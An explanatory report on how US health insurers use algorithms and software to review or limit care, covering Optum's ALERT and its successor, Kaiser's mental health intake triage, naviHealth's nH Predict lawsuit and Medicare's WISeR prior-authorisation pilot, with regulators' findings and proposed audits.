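UnitedHealth has plans in every state, and no single regulator oversees them all. The Labor Department told ProPublica that ERISA bars it from enforcing the parity law directly against an insurance company. It therefore reached an agreement covering self-funded plans nationwide and worked with New York to cover insured plans there. No agreement covered insured plans in most other states or Medicaid plans, over which the department has no authority.

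In the settlement, UnitedHealth promised not to deny coverage as a result of ALERT, according to Manatt's summary. For New York members only, it also promised not to contact therapists through ALERT in order to limit care. These terms were narrower than the Star Tribune's report that UnitedHealthcare had agreed to stop using the algorithms. UnitedHealth did say it no longer used ALERT, according to Stempel (2021).

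The same terms allowed UnitedHealth to set up "a different concurrent review program" that could lead to denials. In New York, it had to wait until 2023 and tell the attorney general first. For self-funded plans elsewhere, it could start one without waiting, though the parity law and ERISA still applied.

Massachusetts's agreement defined ALERT as any algorithm-based process, "however named", that Optum used then or in the future to manage routine outpatient care, so Optum could not escape the terms by renaming the software. But this protection covered only people with Harvard Pilgrim's insured plans.

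### Outpatient Care Engagement

Optum's newer programme, Outpatient Care Engagement, also uses claims and clinical data to find patients who have more therapy than average. ProPublica found that the programme had more than 50 care advocates in 2024, led by the former director of ALERT. The advocates phoned therapists from the same number as before and used nearly the same script. The team did thousands of reviews a month, mainly in plans that the earlier cases did not cover.

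The programme flags up to 10% of cases, compared with up to 15% of patients under ALERT. One of its thresholds is slightly higher, at more than 30 sessions in eight months, while the other is still two sessions a week for six weeks. Eight months is almost 35 weeks, so a patient who attends weekly and rarely misses a session will still exceed 30 sessions.

Optum's next step depends on the plan. In about 20 states' Medicaid programmes, it holds what it calls consultations, in which a care advocate discusses the treatment plan with the therapist. In 2024, these programmes included Medicaid plans in Massachusetts and New York, which those states' earlier agreements had not covered.

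Elsewhere, Optum reviews medical necessity and can refuse to pay. It uses this stricter method for psychological testing and autism therapy in Medicaid plans in about 20 states. It also uses it for routine therapy in about 18 states and Washington, D.C., for people in plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid. CMS told ProPublica that the federal parity law does not apply to these plans. Regulators therefore cannot use the parity argument they made against ALERT for some of the patients whose routine therapy Optum can still refuse to cover.

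Optum's spokesperson, Christine Hauser, said that the new programme complies with federal law and is separate from ALERT, which the company has discontinued. She described the reviews as part of ensuring that patients get safe, effective and affordable treatment. She also said that therapists can opt out of the consultations and that the consultations do not lead to denials. Tennessee's Medicaid agency told ProPublica that therapists who decline to take part face no consequences.

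There is also a reasonable case for reviewing long or frequent therapy. Optum does not normally approve these sessions in advance, and some patients may continue for months with a treatment that isn't helping them. A call from another clinician could prompt a useful change. However, Tim Clement of the advocacy group Mental Health America sees "no real clinical rationale" in the reviews and suspects they mostly affect the sickest patients. The thresholds are based only on the number of visits, so they can't distinguish patients whom therapy isn't helping from those it is keeping out of hospital.

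Jordan Bracht, a therapist in Oklahoma, had two patients in a combined Medicare and Medicaid plan, both with dissociative identity disorder, a severe condition in which a person's identity is fragmented. She saw each twice a week. In 2024, a care advocate left a message saying that the case would go to peer review if she did not reply within a week. Reviewers then pressed her to say when the therapy would end, and she felt this ignored how ill her patients were. ProPublica does not report that Optum denied their sessions.

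In 2022, Optum flagged Chanelle Henderson's Virginia practice for long sessions, which she said her patients needed because she treats trauma. A reviewer went on to ask about other patients and a therapist whom Henderson supervised, and UnitedHealth then audited two years of the practice's records. It demanded about $20,000 back, partly because the practice was too small under its rules to bill for supervised therapists. UnitedHealth dropped that rule during the audit and eventually halved its demand. The companies did not answer ProPublica's questions about the case. Some of the dispute was about billing rules, which an insurer may legitimately check, but the experience might well make a therapist hesitate to offer long sessions again.

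Optum's internal documents instruct the team to reduce "overutilization and benefit expense when appropriate", and estimate that managing outliers will contribute to savings of up to $52 million. In 2024, employees who reviewed medical necessity had a target of 160 reviews each and averaged 180. Unlike the target that regulators alleged under ALERT, this one counts completed reviews whatever their result, so it rewards speed, but an employee can meet it by approving everything.

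ProPublica also found that a recent Optum manual for Louisiana's Medicaid plan still described the original ALERT. Hauser did not explain why. The manual may have been out of date, or Optum may still have been running the old programme there.

If the consultations can't end in a denial, they can save money only if therapists change what they do after the call. Some of those changes may be good for patients. A state Medicaid agency could measure how much therapy the calls remove by comparing patients' visits before and after a consultation with those of similar patients whose therapists received no call. It would need the comparison group because many people who have a lot of therapy in one period have less in the next, even without a call. It would also have to check how many patients later went into hospital.

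## Kaiser Permanente: apps and call centres that sort patients seeking mental health care

Kaiser Permanente runs a health plan and the hospitals and doctors' groups that treat its members, so it can decide where a patient goes without refusing anyone's request. The plan has 9.4 million members in California, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Corrective Action Work Plan* (2024). Kaiser sorts people when they first ask for help, whereas Optum's staff questioned therapy that had already begun. In Northern California, licensed therapists used to do this sorting by phone. Since late 2023, clerks or an online questionnaire have done much of it.

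Most of the public detail comes from two complaints that the National Union of Healthcare Workers filed with regulators, NUHW (2025) and NUHW (2026). The union represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health staff in the region, who have had no contract since September 2025. AI was a key issue in their 24-hour strike in March 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026). The union therefore has a reason to show the system at its worst, but its complaints include call scripts and screenshots that Kaiser could easily correct if they were wrong.

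### The old route and the new one

Under the old system, a new patient spoke to a triage clinician, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a short history, asked about self-harm and made a preliminary diagnosis. The patient then went to an emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours or a routine one within ten business days. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist in Oakland, told Romeo that primary care doctors used to refer patients directly, and that Kaiser then contacted the patients to arrange an appointment. About two years ago, she noticed that patients were instead going through an app or non-clinical call staff, or being given a phone number to call.

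Kaiser moved the phone calls to a central line in January 2024. Clerical staff, who generally need only a high school diploma, answer them. They read out one to four questions, depending on the answers, and NUHW says a call typically lasts less than three minutes. A patient who reports thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else goes straight to a licensed clinician at a regional triage centre. The clerk books most other callers with a therapist, or sends those with mild to moderate symptoms to an outside company or to ADAPT, Kaiser's own version of collaborative care. Since April 2025, clerks have also booked urgent appointments.

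The online route, called an e-visit, is for members who think they have anxiety or depression and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist. Members answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions from two standard questionnaires. Kaiser uses all seven questions from the GAD-7 for anxiety but only eight of the nine from the PHQ-9 for depression, leaving out the one about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Instead, the opening page tells people with such thoughts, extreme mood changes or psychotic symptoms to call their local clinic. This relies on patients to recognise their own symptoms, which can be hard for someone with psychosis or mania.

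The union's complaint records four trial runs from 2026, each with a different level of symptoms:

| Depression score (maximum 24) | Anxiety score (maximum 21) | What the e-visit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management, self-care apps or classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy at Kaiser |

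The person in the last row gave the worst possible answer to every question and still got no advice on how soon to be seen. The person in the first row saw only the first four questions, about low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry. Someone whose main problems are sleeping and concentrating might therefore never reach the questions about them.

Four runs are too few to show where Kaiser's cut-offs are. The depression and anxiety scores also rose together each time, so the results don't show what happens to a patient who is very depressed but not anxious. Some of the recommendations may be sensible, since a person with almost no symptoms may well not need a therapist. Meru Health's 12-week programme includes up to four video sessions with a therapist, which may be enough for some people with mild depression. That seems like little support for a patient who scores 14, close to the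 usual threshold of 15 for moderately severe depression.

### Which steps use AI

No public source shows that a language model or a predictive model sorts Kaiser's mental health patients, and the documented steps could all run on fixed rules.

| Step | Who or what sorts the patient | What the two sides dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Call to the central line | A clerk with a branching script | Whether the clerk is making a clinical decision |
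| E-visit | Software that turns answers into a recommendation | Whether it uses AI, and whether a clinician checks the answers |
| Regional triage centre | A licensed clinician | Whether the clerks' questions identify everyone who should go there |

In CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), Kaiser's spokesperson said the e-visit does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine medical necessity, but gave no details of the technology. The e-visit could still use AI in some other role, or it could use a simple scoring rule, which would produce the same four results. For the phone line, Romeo reports that the union quotes Kaiser material describing "built-in logic and algorithm" that identifies a patient's level of distress before the agent schedules care. This could also be a short list of if-then rules.

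Kaiser uses newer AI elsewhere in mental health care. CalMatters reports that Kaiser therapists have objected to transcription tools that record appointments. Staff and reporters sometimes call all of this software "AI", which makes the intake system sound more sophisticated than the evidence suggests.

Kaiser said in a 2025 blog post that a health care professional reviews members' answers in its e-visits, which cover about 30 health concerns, and that members get a reply within four hours. The union's screenshots show a recommendation within seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the answers. These accounts could both be true if the software responds immediately and a professional reviews the answers later. But a patient who has already clicked through to Meru Health may not wait for that review, so it would help only if someone contacted the patients the software had misdirected.

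Another Kaiser spokesperson told Romeo that licensed clinicians make all assessment, triage and treatment decisions. That is consistent with the scripts only if Kaiser counts the clerk's choice between a routine appointment and an outside company as scheduling. State law, as NUHW quotes it, lets unlicensed staff ask callers questions on a clinician's behalf but forbids them to use the answers to decide when the patient needs to be seen. The union has a strong case about the phone line under that wording, if the clerks work as it describes. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reports Kaiser's reply that clerks are trained to pass emergencies to clinical staff and that every screen of the e-visit has a number for reaching a live person.

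### What therapists say went wrong

In the most detailed case, from early 2025, a new patient called Kaiser about a week after attempting suicide by overdose. Following the phone script, the clerk asked about thoughts of self-harm "currently or in the last 5 days", and the patient said no. Kaiser booked a routine appointment more than a week away. Within minutes of the patient's arrival, the therapist had to arrange an involuntary psychiatric hold, and the patient went into hospital the same day.

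The union's account comes from a form the therapist filed at the time and from a later interview. A licensed clinician might have received the same "no" to that question, but would probably also have asked about past attempts. Kaiser could fix this fault by adding that question to the script, regardless of who reads it.

Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine to three in just over three years. She has seen delays of weeks and cases in which the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. On a typical day, up to a third of her roughly two dozen calls are with patients who have struggled to get the right care. That share can't be applied to all Kaiser patients, because those the system served well have less reason to speak to her.

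Marcucci-Morris says her patients are much more ill than before, and blames the app and the clerks for making them wait. But even perfect sorting could raise the share of her patients who are severely ill, if it sent milder cases to outside companies. Suppose 20 of every 100 new patients are severely ill. If Kaiser's own therapists see all 100, 20% of their caseload is severe. If Kaiser sends 50 of the milder cases to outside companies, the share rises to 40%, though no one's health has changed. The delays she describes would need separate evidence.

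In a letter to state legislators, Kaiser Permanente (2025) reported an average wait of six days for non-urgent appointments, well within the state's limit of ten business days. This average only covers waits after somebody has decided that a case isn't urgent, so it doesn't show whether that decision was right. If the patient who had taken an overdose was seen within ten business days, that appointment would count as on time.

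### What regulators have found

The California Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC) fined Kaiser $4 million in 2014, well before the e-visit, over long waits between therapy appointments. Complaints about Kaiser's behavioural care rose by 20% in 2021, and the department opened a survey of the plan in May 2022. That August it began investigating whether patients were getting timely appointments during a therapists' strike.

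Both inquiries led to a settlement in October 2023. DMHC (2023) announced a $50 million fine, the largest it had ever imposed on a health plan, and a pledge by Kaiser to spend $150 million over five years on behavioural health programmes across the state. Kaiser had to pay $40 million of the fine that month and the other $10 million only if it failed to meet the terms, according to the Sacramento Bee. The department had found cancelled appointments, too few high-level treatment facilities and poor handling of complaints. Kaiser agreed to hire an outside consultant and to:

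- monitor waiting times and step in when its medical groups could not provide care
- offer first and follow-up appointments on time
- arrange care outside its network when its own clinicians had no openings
- base treatment on each patient's needs, in line with parity law

Kaiser's consultants sent a survey to 380,000 current and former members, of whom just over 6,000 replied, and found that the many phone numbers and steps confused people. Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026) lists parts of the new intake system among the improvements made in response, including a redesigned "front door", a single phone line and online booking in Northern California. The union calls the phone line illegal, while Kaiser presents it to the regulator as progress. A simpler route probably helps people who would otherwise give up, but it could also send more of them to the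 wrong place.

The department's final survey report in February 2025 found that Kaiser was still failing to offer some routine and urgent appointments on time and did not adequately oversee suicide risk screening, as LAist reported. NUHW says that 19 of the 20 deficiencies remained uncorrected. Kaiser said it was by then exceeding state requirements. The union argues that the e-visit repeats the suicide screening violation, but the passage it quotes criticises Kaiser's oversight of screening in general and does not mention the e-visit.

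Kaiser submitted its correction plan ten months after the settlement. The work was supposed to end in October 2025, but the April 2026 report gives completion dates as late as the third quarter of 2026 for some of it. According to the same report, Kaiser has added about 17,400 mental health clinicians to its network since 2022 and met the state's access rules throughout the year to December 2025.

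A federal case dealt more directly with how Kaiser sorts patients. In a February 2026 settlement with the US Department of Labor, Kaiser agreed to pay more than $28 million to members who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. According to the announcement, Kaiser had "used patient responses to questionnaires to improperly prevent patients from receiving care". Kaiser told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI, which is plausible because a plan can misuse questionnaires without it. The settlement is the strongest official support for the therapists' complaint, although the period it covers began before the current system.

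DMHC confirmed in July 2026 that it was investigating the e-visit complaint, the first it had received from a union about a health plan's alleged use of algorithms or AI in behavioural care. Kaiser did not attend a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing that month. The board later adopted a resolution urging the company to limit its use of AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). The city does not regulate the plan, but it has some influence as a customer because local public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025.

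### How AI intake tools have done elsewhere

Rogers Behavioral Health, a treatment provider with facilities in ten states, uses AI at intake. In late 2024 it announced a partnership with Limbic, whose products include an intake chatbot and a voice agent. Erin Quinlan, who works at a Rogers facility in Wisconsin, told Romeo that a patient at very severe risk of suicide had been placed in an intensive outpatient programme instead of inpatient care. She estimates that at least one person in a typical group of eight or more should not be there. Rogers replied that only its licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement. Without a similar estimate from before 2024, it is hard to tell how much the software has affected placements.

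Limbic's chatbot has a longer record in England, where NHS Talking Therapies services treat anxiety and depression and accept patients who refer themselves. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) covered 64,862 patients at nine of these services. Use of the chatbot was associated with shorter assessments and waits, fewer dropouts, better allocation to treatment and higher recovery rates. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) covered 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% overall and by 29% among ethnic minority patients at services that adopted the chatbot, while overall referrals at comparison services rose by 6%.

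Researchers at Limbic led both studies, and neither assigned patients or services at random. Services that adopt a chatbot may also be improving in other ways. Still, the results reasonably suggest that people will use such a tool and that it can save clinicians' time. They provide little evidence about Kaiser's e-visit, because the English chatbot collected information for a clinician who then assessed the patient. Rollwage and colleagues attributed the benefits largely to the clinician having that information before the assessment. At Kaiser, patients get a recommendation first and may not speak to a clinician until their first appointment, if they have one.

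### What Kaiser would have to publish

Kaiser could start by publishing the full scripts, the e-visit's cut-offs and the dates it changed them. It would also need to report how many people took each route and what happened to them over the next three months, including emergency visits, hospital admissions and suicide attempts. The most important outcomes to report are those of people who received only apps and classes, since no therapist is likely to notice if they get worse.

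These counts would still miss patients who never came back, so Kaiser would also need a blind check of a random sample, as with a diagnosis-code flag. Licensed clinicians could phone people within a day of first contact. If they called 1,000 people whom Kaiser had classed as non-urgent and judged 20 of them urgent, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. Of every 3,000 people classed as non-urgent, roughly 40 to 90 would be waiting too long.

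A fair test would compare the apps and call centres with the earlier triage clinicians, who also made mistakes. Kaiser should have the appointment and hospital data to count how many patients booked as non-urgent in 2022 and in 2025 needed emergency care before they were seen. The 2022 count would have to exclude the weeks of that year's strike, when cancelled appointments made waits longer.

Reviewing a sample of 1,000 calls would be a small addition to Kaiser's existing checks. The company says it audited more than 50,000 behavioural health treatment plans between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and it is developing a report on how many patients referred to outside clinicians reach one. But a member whom the e-visit sent to a meditation app probably has no treatment plan, so the audits would miss them.

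## nH Predict: a length-of-stay prediction used in Medicare Advantage

nH Predict is software that estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home after leaving hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses it to manage care for private Medicare plans, and patients are suing UnitedHealth over it in federal court. The dispute is about rehabilitation after illness or injury, not mental health care. But insurers also decide how long to pay for psychiatric hospital stays and courses of therapy, and they could predict those in much the same way.

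### How the prediction works

A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical abilities, including how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software compares the patient with about 6 million earlier patients in a database. Within minutes, it estimates the length of stay, the hours of therapy and the help the patient will need at home. In an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe a case in which the software estimated a 17-day stay for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

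Several former employees said the estimates were useful for understanding what care a patient was likely to need. But some people will always need care for longer than similar patients did. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni warned that the neediest patients would suffer if an insurer treated the estimate as a limit.

Past stays are also a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of racial bias in a cost-based algorithm, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". People leave nursing homes because they have recovered, but also because they can't pay or have bad insurance, and a model trained on their stays can't distinguish between these reasons. If naviHealth adds stays that ended with a denial to its database, later predictions could become even shorter. In 2023, the company could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the predictions' accuracy.

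### From a prediction to a deadline

In 2022, naviHealth set care coordinators a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days could stay 101.

Even if the predictions were accurate on average, a coordinator could miss this target by chance. Suppose the software predicts 17 days for each of 300 patients and is right on average, but the time they actually need has a standard deviation of eight days. A coordinator who lets everyone stay exactly as long as necessary will exceed the 3% margin about 13% of the time and the 1% margin about 36% of the time. The safest way to meet the target is to aim for stays shorter than predicted. The change between the two targets may have been less severe than this example suggests,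 because the 2023 target counted patients who quickly went back to hospital or home, and the 2022 document did not mention them.

Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. naviHealth replied that it used the target as one of several measures and did not apply it to an individual patient's care. But a training document told coordinators that if a nursing home objected to a discharge, they should say the prediction came from comparable patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

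There is a good case for shortening some stays. Nursing homes have a history of keeping Medicare patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Optum staff reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care, but that figure doesn't show how many of the days naviHealth cut were unnecessary.

naviHealth's physicians, not the coordinators, decided whether to deny care. In 2021, staff complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

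The clearest evidence linking a prediction to a denial is from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. Frances Walter, who was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, was in a nursing home and covered by another insurer. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth physician cited that number in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

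Patients who won an appeal could soon face another denial. One former coordinator said a supervisor had told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could begin another review. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in 2022 and then lost a third. He arrived home with a fever, did not recognise his wife the next morning, and spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Nursing home staff might have treated the infection sooner if he had stayed, though the discharge may not have caused it. naviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because an obstacle to going home has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the appeal decision.

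### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) relies on declarations from two people. According to them, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 coordinators may approve care or refer the case to one of its 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the tool to deny care.

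UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, but it does not accept that the tool influences the decisions made at those reviews. If a coordinator schedules a review for day 17 instead of day 25, a physician can end coverage eight days earlier without seeing the prediction.

### The class action

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group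 admits the injuries and that Lokken's care after the denial was not covered, but denies most of the other allegations.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the patients pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, much as Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would. The patients could win this claim without proving that anyone needed more care.

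The plaintiffs argue, as one basis for damages, that they overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get it (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026)). In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

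The patients should get a good deal of evidence about how naviHealth used the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, staff incentives and the company's internal AI review board, some dating back to 2017. The patients can therefore compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. But UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind the tool, so the patients will find it hard to test its predictions.

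As of early September 2026, the court had not certified a class. In May, it gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, it extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), so these dates may have changed. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

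### Why 90% is not the error rate

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that the number comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If those figures are right and UnitedHealth stopped paying for 100,000 patients, 200 of them appealed and 180 won. Nobody reconsidered the other 99,800 denials. The error rate across all 100,000 would be 0.18% if those 99,800 were all correct and 99.98% if they were all wrong. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the true rate is likely to be below 90%, but it can't be calculated from the appeals alone.

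The 0.2% figure is doubtful as a share of the patients who lost coverage. Ross and Herman report more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against Medicare Advantage plans ending rehabilitation coverage. If 0.2% of the patients who lost coverage had filed these appeals, about 114 million people would have lost it, but the programme has roughly 31 million members. The figure would make more sense as a share of all members.

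An overturned denial is also different from a wrong prediction. If the software predicts 17 days and the patient needs 25, the prediction is eight days short whether or not anyone appeals. A patient such as Bent can win more than one appeal, so a count of successful appeals may count the same patient and prediction twice. Measuring the software's error would take a blind check of a random sample of patients.

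### The Senate and inspector general reports

In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handled post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) report in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that denial rates also rose sharply at CVS and Humana as they used more AI.

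UnitedHealthcare handed its reviews to naviHealth in the same month that it started using the software. The timing of the rise in denials is suspicious, but new reviewers and new instructions could have raised the denial rate even without the software's predictions. The pandemic also began soon afterwards and may have changed which patients went into nursing homes.

The inspector general of the federal health department published two further reports in June 2026. They cover 19 companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The first three columns below are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is the product of the second and third.

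| Place of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The three kinds of care differ widely in the usual overturn rate, but much less in the share of all denials that were overturned. For nursing homes, at least 17% of denials were overturned on appeal. Nobody appealed 82% of the denials, so whether those would have stood can't be determined from appeals.

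Companies denied between 0.4% and 23% of requests for nursing home care. The American Hospital Association reports that UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS had higher denial rates than most companies for the two kinds of hospital-level care. CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term hospital care, according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The share of inpatient rehabilitation denials that were overturned ranged from 14% to 86% across companies.

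naviHealth handled half of all the nursing home requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the reviews themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) treats the high overturn rate across the industry as a sign that some patients were initially refused necessary care. KFF adds that an insurer may also reverse a denial because losing before the independent reviewer could lower the plan's quality rating.

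These figures are very weak evidence about nH Predict, because they cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending stays that had already begun. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, and the nursing home data are from June 2024. It also says naviHealth doesn't use the tool for long-term care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation, where denial rates were highest. If UnitedHealth is right, naviHealth was denying more nursing home admissions than its competitors without using the software.

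Written rules can restrict care too. Ross and Herman found that, until November 2023, naviHealth barred its front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. A current and a former employee said that these residents' requests went to physicians, who usually refused them. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex. In June 2024, after naviHealth had dropped the rule, insurers and their contractors across the industry still denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else.

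### What Medicare requires

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of the specific individual", not on software that ignores them. CMS does not let a plan end care based only on a predicted length of stay, and told STAT that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge had already ruled that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that Medicare's contractors could not use unauthorised blanket rules to refuse that therapy.

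nH Predict does use a patient's own age, diagnoses and abilities, so UnitedHealth could argue that its predictions are individual. The duty to reassess is harder to avoid, because a prediction made on arrival can't include an infection that the patient catches in the second week. But CMS's explanation is about the decision to end care. It does not mention performance targets based on predicted stays, or the use of predictions to schedule reviews.

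### A predicted number of sessions or hospital days

No public source documents an insurer using a prediction like this to limit mental health care, but doing so would need little new technology. An insurer could predict a nine-day stay for a patient admitted to hospital with severe depression, schedule a review for day nine, and judge its staff by how closely stays matched the predictions. For outpatients, it could predict a number of therapy sessions and question the therapist when the patient reached that number. A personal prediction would look fairer than ALERT's session thresholds, which were the same for everyone, and might be harder for a therapist to dispute.

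Therapy records would be a particularly bad guide to how much treatment patients need, because many people drop out. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients drop out after three sessions and the other 60 recover after 16. The dropouts lower the average to 10.8 sessions, so a model that predicts the average would allow 11, five too few for every patient who would have recovered.

It is also harder to prove that a psychiatric patient needs a longer stay. A nursing home can show that someone still can't climb stairs or needs intravenous antibiotics, but a psychiatric hospital depends much more on what patients say about themselves. A patient who denies suicidal thoughts one day may have them again the next.

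The Medicare Advantage rule would protect psychiatric patients in those plans, but it does not apply to employer plans or Medicaid. An insurer could safely use length-of-stay predictions for planning, such as booking an outpatient appointment before a patient leaves hospital, if it hid them from the staff who schedule reviews and decide on coverage. It could also test whether the predictions influence decisions by showing them to staff for a randomly chosen half of patients, then comparing the two groups' lengths of stay and readmission rates.

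## WISeR: AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Doctors in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, have rarely needed approval in advance. In January 2026, technology companies hired by CMS began using AI to help review 13 kinds of treatment in six states before Medicare pays for them. The programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), does not apply to mental health visits. But it is the most public American test of AI in prior authorisation, because CMS has published how it pays the companies and a lawsuit has revealed many of its internal records.

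### The treatments under review

WISeR runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to treatments including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, bone cement for fractured vertebrae, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. CMS had already published coverage criteria for these treatments and considers them prone to fraud or overuse, in some cases with good reason. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, cites a federal inspector general's warning that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700% in two years.

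According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency excluded emergencies and tried to avoid treatments that are risky to delay. It also avoided frequent, repeated services such as weekly physical therapy, because they would be complicated to manage. The same reasoning would exclude weekly psychotherapy. The closest item to mental health care on the list in the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* is vagus nerve stimulation, which uses an implant to treat epilepsy and sometimes severe depression.

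WISeR also uses diagnosis codes. For some treatments, a claim is subject to review only if its ICD-10 code is on a published list, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. This diagnosis-code flag only selects cases for review.

### From the request to the decision

Technology companies are the only official participants in WISeR, which is unusual for a CMS pilot (DLA Piper, 2026). Six companies do the reviews. A doctor can send the company a request before treatment, or treat the patient first and then bill Medicare. In the second case, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it and can ask for medical records. This review can take weeks or months.

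The doctor must therefore either make the patient wait or risk being paid late or not at all. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns that slow payments could lead practices to ask patients for deposits or stop offering a treatment. Patients would then lose access even if denials did not increase.

The company should normally answer a request within three days, or two if it is urgent. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask for a peer-to-peer review.

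Patients cannot formally appeal a refusal at this stage. They can appeal only if they have the treatment anyway and Medicare then denies the claim. Before treatment, the doctor must warn them in writing that Medicare may not pay, so patients who can't risk the bill have no way to appeal.

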